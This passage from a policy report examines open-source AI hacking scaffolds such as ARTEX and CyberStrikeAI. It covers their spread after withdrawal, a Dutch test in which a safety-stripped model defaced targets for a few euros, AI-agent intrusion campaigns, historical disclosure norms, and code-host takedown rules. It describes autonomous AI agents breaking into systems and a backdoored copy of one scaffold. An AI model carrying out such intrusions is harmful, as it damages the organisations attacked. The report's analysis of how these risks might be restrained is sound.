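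The figures don't establish The Hacker News's conclusion that the withdrawal had the opposite of its intended effect. Only 831 of the 8,427 addresses appeared before 8 October. Fewer than ten new ones a week appeared in August, so nearly all of the 831 must date from September and early October, at an average of about 150 a week. After the withdrawal the rate was between 900 and 1,300 a week. ARTEX was therefore already spreading much faster than in August when its author withdrew it, and CrowdStrike's report, the FBI alert and the press coverage then made it famous. Some of the new consoles presumably belonged to defenders who had read the same news. The withdrawal clearly did not stop the spread, but without a similar scaffold that stayed online for comparison, nobody can say whether it sped the spread up or slowed it a little.

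It did not stop development either. ReversingLabs, a company that checks software for tampering, examined 184 compiled copies and sorted them into 11 families of forks with the same core. Some had new names, and others were disguised with innocent page titles. That count depends on which copies the company happened to collect, and it doesn't measure how many people use each family. But it means several people were changing the code without its author. Exposed copies of one fork, AntiFox, rose from a handful to around 200 in one week of Shadowserver's scans.

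The FBI and Google both refer to the paid edition, ARTEX PRO, but neither has named its seller, and there are no sales figures. Its existence suggests that someone expects customers to pay for a scaffold they can also get for free, perhaps for support or extra features.

The withdrawal may also have made ARTEX more dangerous to its users. With the official version gone, anyone who wanted it, whether an honest tester or a criminal, had to trust a stranger's copy. On Docker Hub, a site for sharing software, someone had posted a ready-made copy with a backdoor, through which a stranger could take over the user's machine. This copy had about 9,000 downloads, but a scan in early November found only 62 exposed installations of it. The numbers differ so much because some downloads may have been automatic, repeated or never used, and the scan missed every installation behind a firewall. The Cloud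 Security Alliance, an industry body, found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

### The Dutch laboratory test

The Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre tested what ARTEX can do and published the results on 27 November. According to YAC News, the agency connected ARTEX to a version of GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose safety restrictions had been removed. It then gave ARTEX two targets on isolated machines and told it to deface them.

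The harder target was a server running GitLab, which organisations use to store their source code. The GitLab release was two months old and had publicly known weaknesses. ARTEX took over the server in about 35 minutes, with model charges of roughly €2. The other target was a training site with deliberate flaws. ARTEX defaced it in about a minute for less than €0.20.

The 35 minutes began only after ARTEX had the target's GitLab version, which it had trouble identifying. The €2 covers only the model, not servers, preparation or the operator's time. Two targets are too few to estimate a success rate. Even so, an attacker may need only one success, and at €2 each in model costs, €1,000 would pay for 500 attempts.

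The test measured the model and scaffold together. The agency did not run the same model in a different scaffold, or with only a simple loop and a command line, so nobody knows how much of the result was due to ARTEX. The earlier programming tests give some reason to doubt that ARTEX contributed much, because GLM-5.3's score varied by only 0.9 points across three scaffolds. Hacking may be different, but the attack might well have succeeded at a similar price with another scaffold.

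The agency judged that attackers already use such tools in most current incidents, but with mixed results. The agents find creative ways around some defences, then fall back on crude steps that leave obvious traces.

### CyberStrikeAI and the FortiGate campaign

CyberStrikeAI is older than ARTEX and reached attackers earlier. Its developer, who uses the name Ed1s0nZ, built it to let a model operate more than 100 existing security tools. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that an attacker had used AI services, including Claude and DeepSeek, to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. Firewalls control the traffic entering and leaving an organisation's network.

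The security company Team Cymru linked the campaign to CyberStrikeAI after finding the scaffold running at an internet address from which the attacker had searched for vulnerable firewalls, The Hacker News reported in March. This is good evidence that the attacker had the scaffold and used it, but it does not show how much of the campaign the scaffold carried out. Team Cymru saw CyberStrikeAI at only 21 addresses between 20 January and 26 February. *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, an analysis by Arete, a company that responds to cyberattacks, concludes that AI made the campaign more efficient but did not replace technical skill.

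The scaffold stayed online, and ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought it in late September, about six months after the public reports of its use in the firewall campaign. In October an attacker used it against at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how 44 agents shared the work, from finding weaknesses to writing up the results. Each of the 19 organisations had its own report in the same consultancy-style format.

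At the end of November, ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version and said it had permanently removed the project from GitHub and similar sites. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the project had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars by then, and independent forks remained available. ThreatBook warned users to question the safety of any fork, which is sensible given the backdoored copy of ARTEX.

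CyberStrikeAI's last owner, ThreatBook, was an identifiable company with a reputation to protect, while ARTEX's author worked under the pseudonym Autumn-27. This may help explain why ThreatBook withdrew the tool, but neither could recall existing copies. ThreatBook's withdrawal came too recently for anyone to measure its effect. That effect will be easier to judge than that of ARTEX's withdrawal, because Shadowserver was already scanning for CyberStrikeAI every day and had found around 500 exposed copies the week before.

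### Do these scaffolds add capability?

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) summarised its view of AI-driven attacks in the title of a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's judgement that the attacks exploit no new weaknesses and that the agents use tools a typical attacker already has. But the agents work faster, search more thoroughly, learn at once from failure and cost little to run. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might not last. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, by the penetration-testing company TrustedSec, likewise attributes the scaffolds' success to persistence and the number of attempts.

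Italy's national incident response team, CSIRT Italia, was more alarmed. It wrote that autonomous agents had combined minor weaknesses into complex attacks and written malicious code on the spot to get past defences. In its view, even attackers "with little structure" can now achieve an effectiveness and scale that used to require skilled people and ample resources. The FBI similarly wrote that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once.

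Much of the conflict comes from different comparisons. The UK agency compared the agents' methods with those attackers already had, while the Italian team compared what a weak group can do now with what it could do before. A group can become much more dangerous without any new methods if it can use known ones faster and against many more targets. The UK agency accepts this, since it also wrote that the scaffolds bring "an uplift in capability".

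People still disagree about who benefits most from the scaffolds. If the scaffolds mainly save time for people who could already break in, familiar groups will carry out more attacks. If they also let people without that skill break in, new groups will start attacking too, and investigators will have many more people to find.

There is strong evidence of greater speed and scale, including the Dutch test, the 19 matching reports and a rate of up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute in the ConnectWise attack. The evidence that skill no longer matters is weaker. None of these campaigns has been traced to someone known to have been unable to carry it out alone, and the group that Microsoft blamed for the ConnectWise attack was not a beginner. The South Korean attackers' open folders suggest carelessness, but skilled people can be careless too. In Japan, researchers at the security company TrendAI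 examined two other attackers' servers besides the one running CyberStrikeAI. One belonged to an experienced operator who used AI only to write tools and scripts, and who still ran at least six campaigns between January and October.

The intrusion at DIVD does not fit the UK agency's account, because the intruder got in through two previously unknown flaws in the group's helpdesk software. The operator may have already known about the flaws and given them to ARTEX, in which case the scaffold only exploited them. But if ARTEX's agents found the flaws themselves, they did considerably more than quickly try known weaknesses.

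The UK NCSC's assessment could also become outdated without any change to the scaffolds. A week after its post on familiar weaknesses, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two new models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that the agency called this result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The result was for the models, not ARTEX, but operators can connect ARTEX to a model that strong as soon as they have access to one.

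### What would have happened without them

Removing ARTEX alone would probably have changed little for a determined attacker, who could have switched to another scaffold the same day. Shadowserver scans for 15 such scaffolds, and at least 70 of the hosts Censys found were running both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. Still, ARTEX became the most widely deployed scaffold of its kind within months of its release, so its users apparently saw some advantage in it, perhaps only that it was well known.

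It is harder to say what would have happened if nobody had published any hacking scaffold, because capable groups were already building their own. In the spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in late 2025, humans worked for no more than 20 minutes in key phases while Claude worked for several hours, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*. In July 2026, agents working almost autonomously attacked Taiwan's government. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. ARTEX is unlikely to have played a part, because it did not appear on GitHub until 26 July. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks*, published on 5 December 2026, describes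 ARTEX as "one example of a broader shift".

Publication could have made the most difference to less capable groups, and the timing is suggestive. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK agency reported a marked rise since September, the same period in which ARTEX became popular. But the agency attributed the rise to a combination of freely available scaffolds, cheap and capable open models, and illegal resale of access to other models. All of these were spreading at once, and no study has separated their effects.

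Without open scaffolds, the same kinds of attack would probably have come later and, for a while, from fewer people. Strong models can already write and improve scaffolds, so the delay might have been a few months. Even that would have helped, because organisations need time to adopt standard security practice, which the UK agency believes would prevent nearly everything it has seen. But honest testers would have lost tools they use to find weaknesses before attackers do, and nobody has measured how many break-ins those tools prevented. Either way, the decision that mattered was to publish in July, because by the time Autumn-27 reconsidered in October, other people had thousands of copies.

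## Community norms: disclosure, codes of conduct and certification

A community norm is a rule that members of a group enforce on one another, without a court or regulator, by praising, criticising or excluding people. Norms matter for scaffolds because they can influence an author before publication. Once a scaffold is published, the author cannot recall the copies, as ARTEX's author found.

Three older communities have tried to restrain their own members. Amateur rocketry has had the most success, because its associations control things members want, such as insurance and launch sites. Do-it-yourself biologists wrote codes of ethics that nobody could enforce outside the laboratories that adopted them. Security researchers largely agreed on how to report software flaws but never agreed to stop publishing tools that exploit them.

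### SATAN, a scanner released in stages

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a free program that checked computers across a network for known weaknesses and showed the results in a web browser. That day, The Independent quoted an industry newspaper that had compared its release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes".

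Farmer had recently become head of security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. In *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), he recalls that a vice president and some lawyers called him in shortly before SATAN's release. They told him he could give it only to the company's customers, turn it into a product, not release it, or leave. He left and soon returned to his former employer, Sun Microsystems.

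The two authors did accept some limits on timing. *Summary*, a post to a mailing list for system administrators, reproduces their schedule: a first version for selected expert sites on 24 February, a second for selected major sites on 15 March, and a public release on 5 April. CERT, which coordinates responses to internet break-ins, examined an early version and published an advisory for defenders, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (CERT, 1995), two days before the public release.

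The expected wave of attacks did not arrive after SATAN's release. Four days later, Klaus (1995) joked in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* that the internet had survived "another mega hype negative story". Four days was a short time in which to judge the program's effects, but opinion of it did change. O'Reilly's *Protecting Networks with SATAN* (1998) recommended the program to administrators for auditing their own systems.

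SATAN's history is only a partial guide to ARTEX, because ARTEX also carries out the break-in. SATAN found weaknesses but left the break-in to its user, so an attacker still needed some skill.

### The argument over full disclosure

Researchers also argued about how much to publish when they found a flaw. Schneier (2001) writes in *Crypto-Gram* that they first reported flaws to the software's vendor or to CERT, which published nothing until a fix was ready. Vendors had no reason to hurry, and many flaws went unfixed for years. The full disclosure movement began publishing the details instead, often with an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in). Bernstein (2001) argued against even warning the vendor first, because immediate publication with a working exploit punishes the programmer for bad code and forces a quick repair.

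Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed full disclosure for five worms (programs that spread by themselves between computers) that had caused billions of dollars of damage within a year. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), he pointed out that each exploited a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. Some reused the published code and even its file names. Publication had not persuaded people to protect themselves either, since few had installed fixes that had been available for as much as a year.

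Levy (2001) examined Code Red, one of the five worms, and disagreed with Culp. The worm's author had used a more sophisticated method than the published one, so the published details had apparently not helped, although the announcement of the flaw seemed to have prompted the attack. Levy also described a flaw whose details had stayed largely private. Attackers still wrote an exploit for it, while few makers of scanners and intrusion detectors updated their products to look for it. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy, but Code Red was only one worm, and Culp had evidence of direct copying in others.

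Schneier took a position between the two. He wanted researchers to publish details and demonstration code, because vendors dismissed anything less as theoretical. But he thought distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal, because they let people attack without understanding what they are doing. He admitted the line was unclear, since most tools have good and bad uses, and when in doubt he preferred to publish. A hacking scaffold is hard to judge by his test because professional testers have a real use for it, but it takes far less skill to use than the exploits he was worried about.

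Later research supports both sides. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in a 2010 study that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Bilge and Dumitraș found in a 2012 study of files downloaded to 11 million computers that attacks on a flaw increased by up to 100,000 times after it became public. Neither study separates the effect of publishing exploit code from that of announcing the flaw, so Culp's narrower complaint about step-by-step instructions remains unresolved.

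### Deadlines for repairs

Many researchers now compromise by reporting a flaw privately, giving the vendor a fixed period to repair it, and then publishing. Google (2015) listed periods of 45 days at CERT, 90 at Yahoo and 120 at ZDI, a programme that buys flaws from researchers. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days.

Before that, Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. According to the team's regularly updated FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019), by July 2025 the team had set deadlines for 2,131 flaws and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time. The team acknowledges that some vendors fix the flaws it reports before those reported without a deadline, so some of that success may have come from delaying other fixes.

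The deadline works partly because the same companies deal with Project Zero repeatedly and know it will publish. Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five exceptions in 12 years. The team has also changed its rules after complaints. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* describes a dispute in January 2015, when Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software two days before the fix was due. A month later, Google introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a fix.

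AI has now changed this timetable. Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing the details, so that users could install it. The team dropped this delay in November because, according to Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), attackers with AI models can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Project Zero will now publish after 90 days whether or not a fix exists. That period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The team is shortening it gradually because vendors warned that some companies might stop trying if they faced a deadline they could not meet.

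The same change weakens an older defence of publishing exploits. Project Zero argued that its demonstration code rarely helped attackers, because turning it into a real attack took substantial extra work. An agent can now do at least some of that work cheaply.

Scaffold authors cannot simply copy the disclosure deadline used for software flaws. That deadline works because a vendor can fix the flaw, and the danger falls once users install the fix. A hacking scaffold doesn't depend on any particular flaw, so its author has no single vendor to notify and no date after which publication becomes safe.

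### Metasploit and professional acceptance

Metasploit, which HD Moore released in 2003, was much closer to what Schneier had warned about. It gave users a growing collection of exploits and a common way to run them. In Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), Moore recalls that people did not consider Metasploit safe to use or, in many cases, legal. He told The Decibel Podcast that he had rejected proposed disclosure rules that would have barred researchers from sharing exploits. He thought such rules would leave power with software vendors and take it from their customers.

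The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009. Some of its customers had refused to use the software because it came without commercial support and looked like a hackers' tool, according to Enterprise Networking Planet's *Does Metasploit Have a Future?* The logo on its website, a leering hacker in dark glasses, added to that impression. A year after the sale, Moore said in Help Net Security's *Past, present and future of Metasploit* that corporate acceptance had risen dramatically and the number of users had grown fivefold.

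Rapid7 also kept the main project open, although some contributors had feared it would not. Rapid7 (2014) counted 17 code contributors in 2009 and about 150 in 2014. Moore and Rapid7 both had a product to promote, but an independent source supports the change in reputation. Risky Business' *H D Moore sells Metasploit* already called Metasploit a staple for penetration testers at the time of the sale.

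Metasploit's creator, H. D. Moore, kept publishing exploits, and security professionals changed their minds about whether that was acceptable. People who publish attack tools often see this as a hopeful precedent, though the community didn't restrain anyone. Respectability brought Metasploit more users and better support, but criminals could still download the same free version.

### Codes of ethics for home biology

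Do-it-yourself biologists work at home or in community laboratories, outside universities and companies. In 2011 the network DIYbio.org organised two congresses to write a code of ethics for them. According to its *Code of Ethics* page, delegates from five European countries met in London in May, and delegates from six North American groups met in San Francisco in July. The groups were small, and the invitation posted by the Virtual Biosecurity Center asked each European group for only one or two delegates.

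Each congress produced a short list of principles. The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) lists seven, including "Adopt safe practices" and a commitment to peaceful purposes. The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* (2011) also asks people to remain accountable for their actions and for upholding the code. Neither code sets penalties, provides a complaints procedure or appoints anyone to interpret it. DIYbio.org describes both as aspirational and has not formally revised either since 2011.

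Some hobbyists never accepted that a small meeting could speak for them. In notes from July 2011, one writer complained that talks about a code were too private and did not represent the online community, which the writer considered the main one (diyhpl.us, 2011). The writer did not object to each laboratory making its own rules.

Local rules have more force because a laboratory can refuse to let someone use its equipment. While drafting a *Biohacking Code of Conduct*, London Hackspace members considered holding an ethics induction and asking another group for its opinion before anyone could experiment. They also asked what to do about people who experiment on themselves, which neither congress had addressed.

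The FBI tried to build a relationship with the same community. From about 2009, agents from its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate visited community laboratories and attended hobbyists' meetings, and in 2012 the bureau held a workshop for hobbyists in California. The agents wanted them to know whom to call if they saw something suspicious. Some hobbyists were wary, partly because of the case of Steve Kurtz, an artist whom the FBI had investigated in 2004 after police found laboratory equipment and harmless bacteria in his home. Such outreach gives investigators regular contact with people who run or visit laboratories, but it is much less likely to reach somebody who works alone and does not want to meet them.

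The limits of the codes became obvious in October 2017. At a San Francisco conference, Josiah Zayner, a former NASA researcher whose company sold gene-editing kits, injected his arm with DNA intended to alter a muscle gene. The same month, Tristan Roberts injected himself on a live stream with an untested gene therapy for HIV, supplied by the start-up Ascendance Biomedical. Critics could cite the principle of safe practice and supporters could cite the North American code's praise of tinkering, but no one had the authority to decide between them. Exclusion from a community laboratory was no threat to either man, since both had a company's materials.

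The pressure that followed came from the US Food and Drug Administration, which warned in November that selling gene therapies for people to use on themselves was illegal. Zayner said in 2018 that he regretted the public injection and expected that somebody would eventually get hurt.

In a blog post, the Royal Society of Biology argues that people overstate the danger from amateur biologists and overlook the community's culture of responsibility. That may be right, but codes of conduct are only part of the reason the danger is low. Most hobby projects could not cause widespread harm even if their creators wanted them to, and dangerous work is difficult and needs specialised materials.

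### Rockets, certificates and insurance

In the late 1950s, American teenagers excited by the first satellites built rockets by packing homemade fuel into metal tubes, and some were seriously injured when the tubes exploded. The founders of the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) promoted a safety code, factory-made motors, and light rockets made of paper and balsa wood. A second association, Tripoli, later formed around larger rockets.

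Both associations certify members for high-power rockets in three levels:

- Level 1. The member flies a rocket with a motor from the smaller high-power classes and recovers it in good condition while a qualified member watches.
- Level 2. The member passes a written test and makes a successful flight with a more powerful motor.
- Level 3. Experienced members review the rocket's design and construction before a flight with a motor from the largest classes.

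The certificate is worth having because sellers ask for it before supplying a high-power motor. Membership also brings liability insurance, which many landowners require, and access to clubs that find launch sites and get permission to use the airspace. A member who ignores the safety code can lose all of this. Someone could still make a motor and launch it alone in a desert, but for most hobbyists that would be more expensive, more dangerous and less fun.

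The associations did not achieve this alone. Many US states have adopted fire codes that require certification for high-power rocketry, so a seller who skips the check may be breaking the law. It is also hard to measure how many accidents certification has prevented, because there is no comparable group of uncertified hobbyists.

The associations could also represent their members against the government. In 1994 the US explosives bureau, ATF, wrote to the manufacturer Aerotech that the usual propellant in large hobby motors was an explosive. The two associations sued in 2000, arguing that the propellant burns rather than explodes. *Tripoli Rocketry Assoc. v. United States Bureau Of Alcohol, Tobacco And Firearms*, a summary of a 2002 ruling in the dispute, puts their membership at about 9,000. A club president told News On 6 (2009) that the classification had hurt the hobby "in a big way".

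An appeals court ruled in 2006 that ATF had not adequately explained its decision. Later that year, ATF's *Commerce in Explosives* (2006) confirmed an exemption for motors with no more than 62.5 grams of propellant, but this did little for people flying larger ones. A district court threw out the classification on 16 March 2009, according to ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009).

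Two days after winning a nine-year case, the associations published instructions telling members not to assume that the ruling took effect at once and to consult a lawyer if unsure (TRA/NAR, 2009). The associations' authority is most useful in cases like this, when members want to know what they can now do and a recognised body can tell them to wait.

### Norms among scaffold authors

Norms in these communities were strongest when members expected to deal with one another again and the group could withhold something they wanted. It also helped if the people who might cause accidents could see them happen, and if members accepted someone's right to set the standard. Rocketry met all four conditions. Project Zero met enough of them to make its disclosure deadlines work, while the biology codes met them only inside individual laboratories.

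Scaffold authors have relatively little to lose by breaking community norms. They need a computer, access to a model and somewhere to host the code, and the community supplies none of these. It can offer attention, contributions and perhaps a job, which matter to people who publish under their own names. An author who uses a pseudonym can abandon it and start again. Even for a named author, the threat of losing these benefits may be weak. Dan Farmer lost a job over SATAN, a network security scanner he co-wrote, and quickly found another.

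A norm against publishing a scaffold would also have to persuade more people than a rocketry club does, because one person who refuses to take down a copy of open code can supply everyone else. A club can expel one dangerous member without affecting the others. In *I'm not going to remove the repository*, Cox (2026) reports that several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in November. The title is one of the answers he got when he asked them about requests to remove it.

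Scaffold authors have difficulty seeing accidents because the damage happens on other people's computers. ARTEX's author withdrew it the day after a security company reported the attacks, so they may have cared about misuse, or at least about being blamed for it. But the report came too late to affect the decision to publish.

The norms that hacking scaffolds have adopted so far mostly depend on the user's honesty. CyberStrikeAI's page carried a notice telling people to use it only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. Such a notice can warn a careless beginner, but The Hacker News judged that this one had done little to stop attackers. That is unsurprising, because it required no proof of permission and someone planning a break-in already intends to break the law.

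CyberStrikeAI's developers also advertised human oversight and a record that users could replay and audit. These features make sense for a professional who must explain an agent's actions to a client. Like safe defaults, they prevent accidents among people who leave them on, but an attacker can remove them.

ThreatBook adopted a stronger rule when it ended the open version in November 2026, and now offers a closed edition with more advanced features only to "verified enterprises". This resembles rocketry's certificates, since the seller checks the buyer and has something to withhold. Rapid7 did the opposite with Metasploit. But the restriction covers only the closed edition, and anyone content with the old open version can use a fork. There is no public evidence yet of how carefully ThreatBook checks its customers.

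Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing tool, suggests how far such control might go. Martin (2026), in *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after 'AI-driven' security incident*, reports that the tool's owner, Fortra, revoked every licence in December 2026 after a security incident and issued a new version that rejects the old ones. No open-source developer could do that. Even for commercial tools, though, licence checks are much less effective against criminals and state-backed groups than against customers, because those groups have used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike for years.

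SATAN's staged release may be the most practical norm to revive. A developer could give a hacking scaffold to national security agencies and intrusion-detection companies several weeks before releasing it publicly. They could learn to recognise its traffic and exposed consoles, and publish advice in time for the first attacks. This would not prevent misuse, and some defenders would need longer than a few weeks. But it would only delay the release, and a single project can do it without waiting for others to agree. However, a developer who skipped it would lose very little unless an employer, a sponsor or a code host made early notice a condition of its support.

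## Rules set by code hosts, model hubs and payment companies

A code host can take a project offline without its author's consent, which no community of programmers can do. Model hubs, where people share model files, have the same power over models. Payment companies can refuse to handle a site's card payments unless it changes what it hosts. All of these companies act under their own terms of service, so they can act without a court order and rewrite their rules within weeks.

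These companies also decide for themselves when to act. GitHub, which hosted both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, deliberately protects dual-use security code. Its policy grew out of a 2021 dispute over an exploit for software made by its parent company.

### The Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, released fixes for four flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Attackers were already using the flaws to break into servers around the world. Eight days later the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub that showed how to exploit them. GitHub removed it within hours, saying its rules barred exploits for flaws under active attack.

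Many people alleged that GitHub had acted at Microsoft's request, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*. Dave Kennedy, founder of TrustedSec, protested that Microsoft had removed code that attacked its own product after fixes were available. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher known for stopping the WannaCry worm in 2017, replied that more than 50,000 servers still lacked the fixes and that publishing a ready-made attack was reckless. He also doubted that Microsoft was involved, because he had seen GitHub remove code that attacked other companies' products.

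GitHub then drafted revised rules and asked for public comment in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021). The draft separated "actively harmful content" from code kept for research. Some researchers thought this wording would make matters worse. After a month of comments, GitHub adopted a version that explicitly permits dual-use research into flaws, malware and exploits, and assumes that the people who post it mean well. GitHub still bars using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or lost data, according to *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021).

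### How GitHub restricts dual-use code

The policy in force in 2026 keeps this approach. A complaint about a hacking tool goes through roughly four stages:

1. Report. GitHub recommends that owners of risky projects post a disclaimer and a contact address, so that people can complain to them before complaining to GitHub. It does not require either.
2. Review. GitHub considers whether the project directly supports an unlawful attack, for example by delivering malware or controlling infected computers, and whether it had a dual-use purpose before the abuse began. Code with such a purpose normally stays.
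3. Restriction. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may limit access in order to interrupt an attack that is still going on. Usually it puts the code behind a login. It removes code only as a last resort, where a login is impossible, as with a gist (a short snippet posted on its own page). Jang had posted his Exchange code as a gist.
4. Appeal. GitHub tries to contact the owner, who can ask for the code back. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub does not intend them to purge a tool or its copies from the site for good.

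Requiring a login is a low barrier because accounts are free, but it stops malware from fetching the code anonymously and may leave a record of which accounts downloaded it.

GitHub gives less protection to code on npm, a registry it owns from which programs install components automatically, than to code on its main site. It regards npm as a place for using code rather than researching it. GitHub could therefore accept a scaffold as source code on its main site but reject the same scaffold as a package on npm.

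These rules suit exploits better than hacking scaffolds. Restricting an exploit for a few weeks gives people time to patch the flaw it uses, but no single patch makes a scaffold harmless. ARTEX also had a plausible dual-use purpose from the start, and the attackers who used it ran it on their own servers, so GitHub was not delivering anything to their victims. GitHub keeps "full discretion" over how to punish violations, but to remove ARTEX permanently it would have to read its policy very broadly or change it.

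As far as public reports show, GitHub did neither. Autumn-27 and ThreatBook withdrew their own projects, but other people's copies stayed up. One ARTEX fork was advertised as a continuously maintained open-source version, YAC News reported. ThreatBook may have had a commercial reason to act as well as a reputational one. Its *News Releases* show that in October it launched RedAgents, a penetration-testing product that now includes the closed edition of CyberStrikeAI.

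### Copyright complaints and forks

GitHub can remove thousands of copies of a project at once, and it does so in response to copyright complaints. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* counts 2,661 copyright notices in 2025, affecting 47,228 repositories. A repository contains a project's files and their change history, and each fork, or copy, of a project has its own repository.

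Copyright takedown notices sent to GitHub follow the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that shields hosts from liability if they act on valid complaints. Before disabling a repository, GitHub often gives the owner a chance to change the files. If the owner does so and the complainant then does not respond for more than two weeks, GitHub treats the complaint as dropped, according to its *DMCA Takedown Policy*. If the owner changes nothing, or the complaint covers the whole repository, GitHub disables the repository. The owner can contest this with a counter-notice.

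GitHub used to disable every fork automatically along with the original. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that the company stopped because forks can differ significantly from the original. GitHub began requiring complainants to name each fork, but it can now act against the entire network if the original and its forks number more than 100 and the complainant alleges that all or most of them infringe.

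In November 2026 a complaint about four files affected 102,000 repositories this way. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes the project, Wand-Enhancer, which unlocked the paid features of an app for cheating in computer games. The developer deleted the four files and announced nine days later that the project would no longer be maintained. When Van der Sar checked, the original repository was online with about 1,100 forks. The fall from 102,000 overstates how much development stopped, because the project had told ordinary users to build the program in their own forks. Anyone who had already built it could presumably keep using it.

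Such broad removals also affect people they weren't aimed at. When the source code of Claude Code leaked, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice listing 96 forks. GitHub removed about 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Anthropic said the wider removal was unintentional and asked GitHub to limit it to the 96 listed forks.

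A determined uploader can also outlast the complaints. Van der Sar, in *Pirate Site Movix's Source Code Survives Four Rounds of GitHub Takedowns*, follows a French anti-piracy group that spent most of 2026 trying to remove the code of an illegal streaming site:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 March | GitHub blocked the first copy on the day of the complaint |
| 14 April | GitHub blocked a second copy from the same account, also within the day |
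| Early May | A new account was hosting the code |
| 23 September | GitHub blocked that copy a day after the complaint, but its forks stayed up |
| 24 September | Another new account posted the code |
| 13 November | GitHub blocked forks that the group had now named individually |
| 15 November | The copy from 24 September received an update |

GitHub responded quickly to each notice it received. The code survived because the group took months to send some notices, while the uploader needed less than a day to start again. The group had asked GitHub in April to ban the first account, but that account was still active in November.

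GitHub does not handle every complaint so quickly. On 31 August 2026, a software developer reported a project that was using his product's name and logo without permission, and a colleague's scan of its installer produced numerous malware warnings. The project was still online on 24 September, according to Successful Software's *Github has not removed malicious imitation software after 3 weeks* (2026). One case cannot show how long GitHub usually takes, but it acted overnight on a copyright notice that same week, probably because the DMCA gives hosts a legal incentive to act quickly.

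Almost nobody who might want ARTEX removed can use a copyright claim, the quickest way to get many copies taken down. Autumn-27 released it under the AGPL, a licence that lets anyone copy, change and republish the code as long as they keep the same terms. Autumn-27 cannot revoke that permission from people who follow the terms, and a victim of an attack owns no copyright in the code.

### Image models of real people

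Like scaffold authors, hobbyists who adapt image-generating models add abilities to a model that someone else has released. They mostly use LoRAs, small files produced by fine-tuning that adjust a model to draw a particular style, object or person.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study, found almost 35,000 model files made to depict real people on two model hubs, Civitai and Hugging Face, with most on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the files, and the people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making such a file took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Many of the listings signalled that the files were meant for making sexual images, though the number of downloads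 doesn't measure how many people made abusive images or how many images they made.

Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people on its site, but it allowed models that generate likenesses of real people. It could not control what users made with those models after downloading them.

The pressure to go further came partly from payment companies. Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content in April 2025, and in May its card processor cut it off because the site allowed explicit AI-generated material. That month Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual AI Porn Ecosystem*, reported that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Payment pressure was therefore not the only cause, but it helped bring about a ban that two years of press criticism had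 not.

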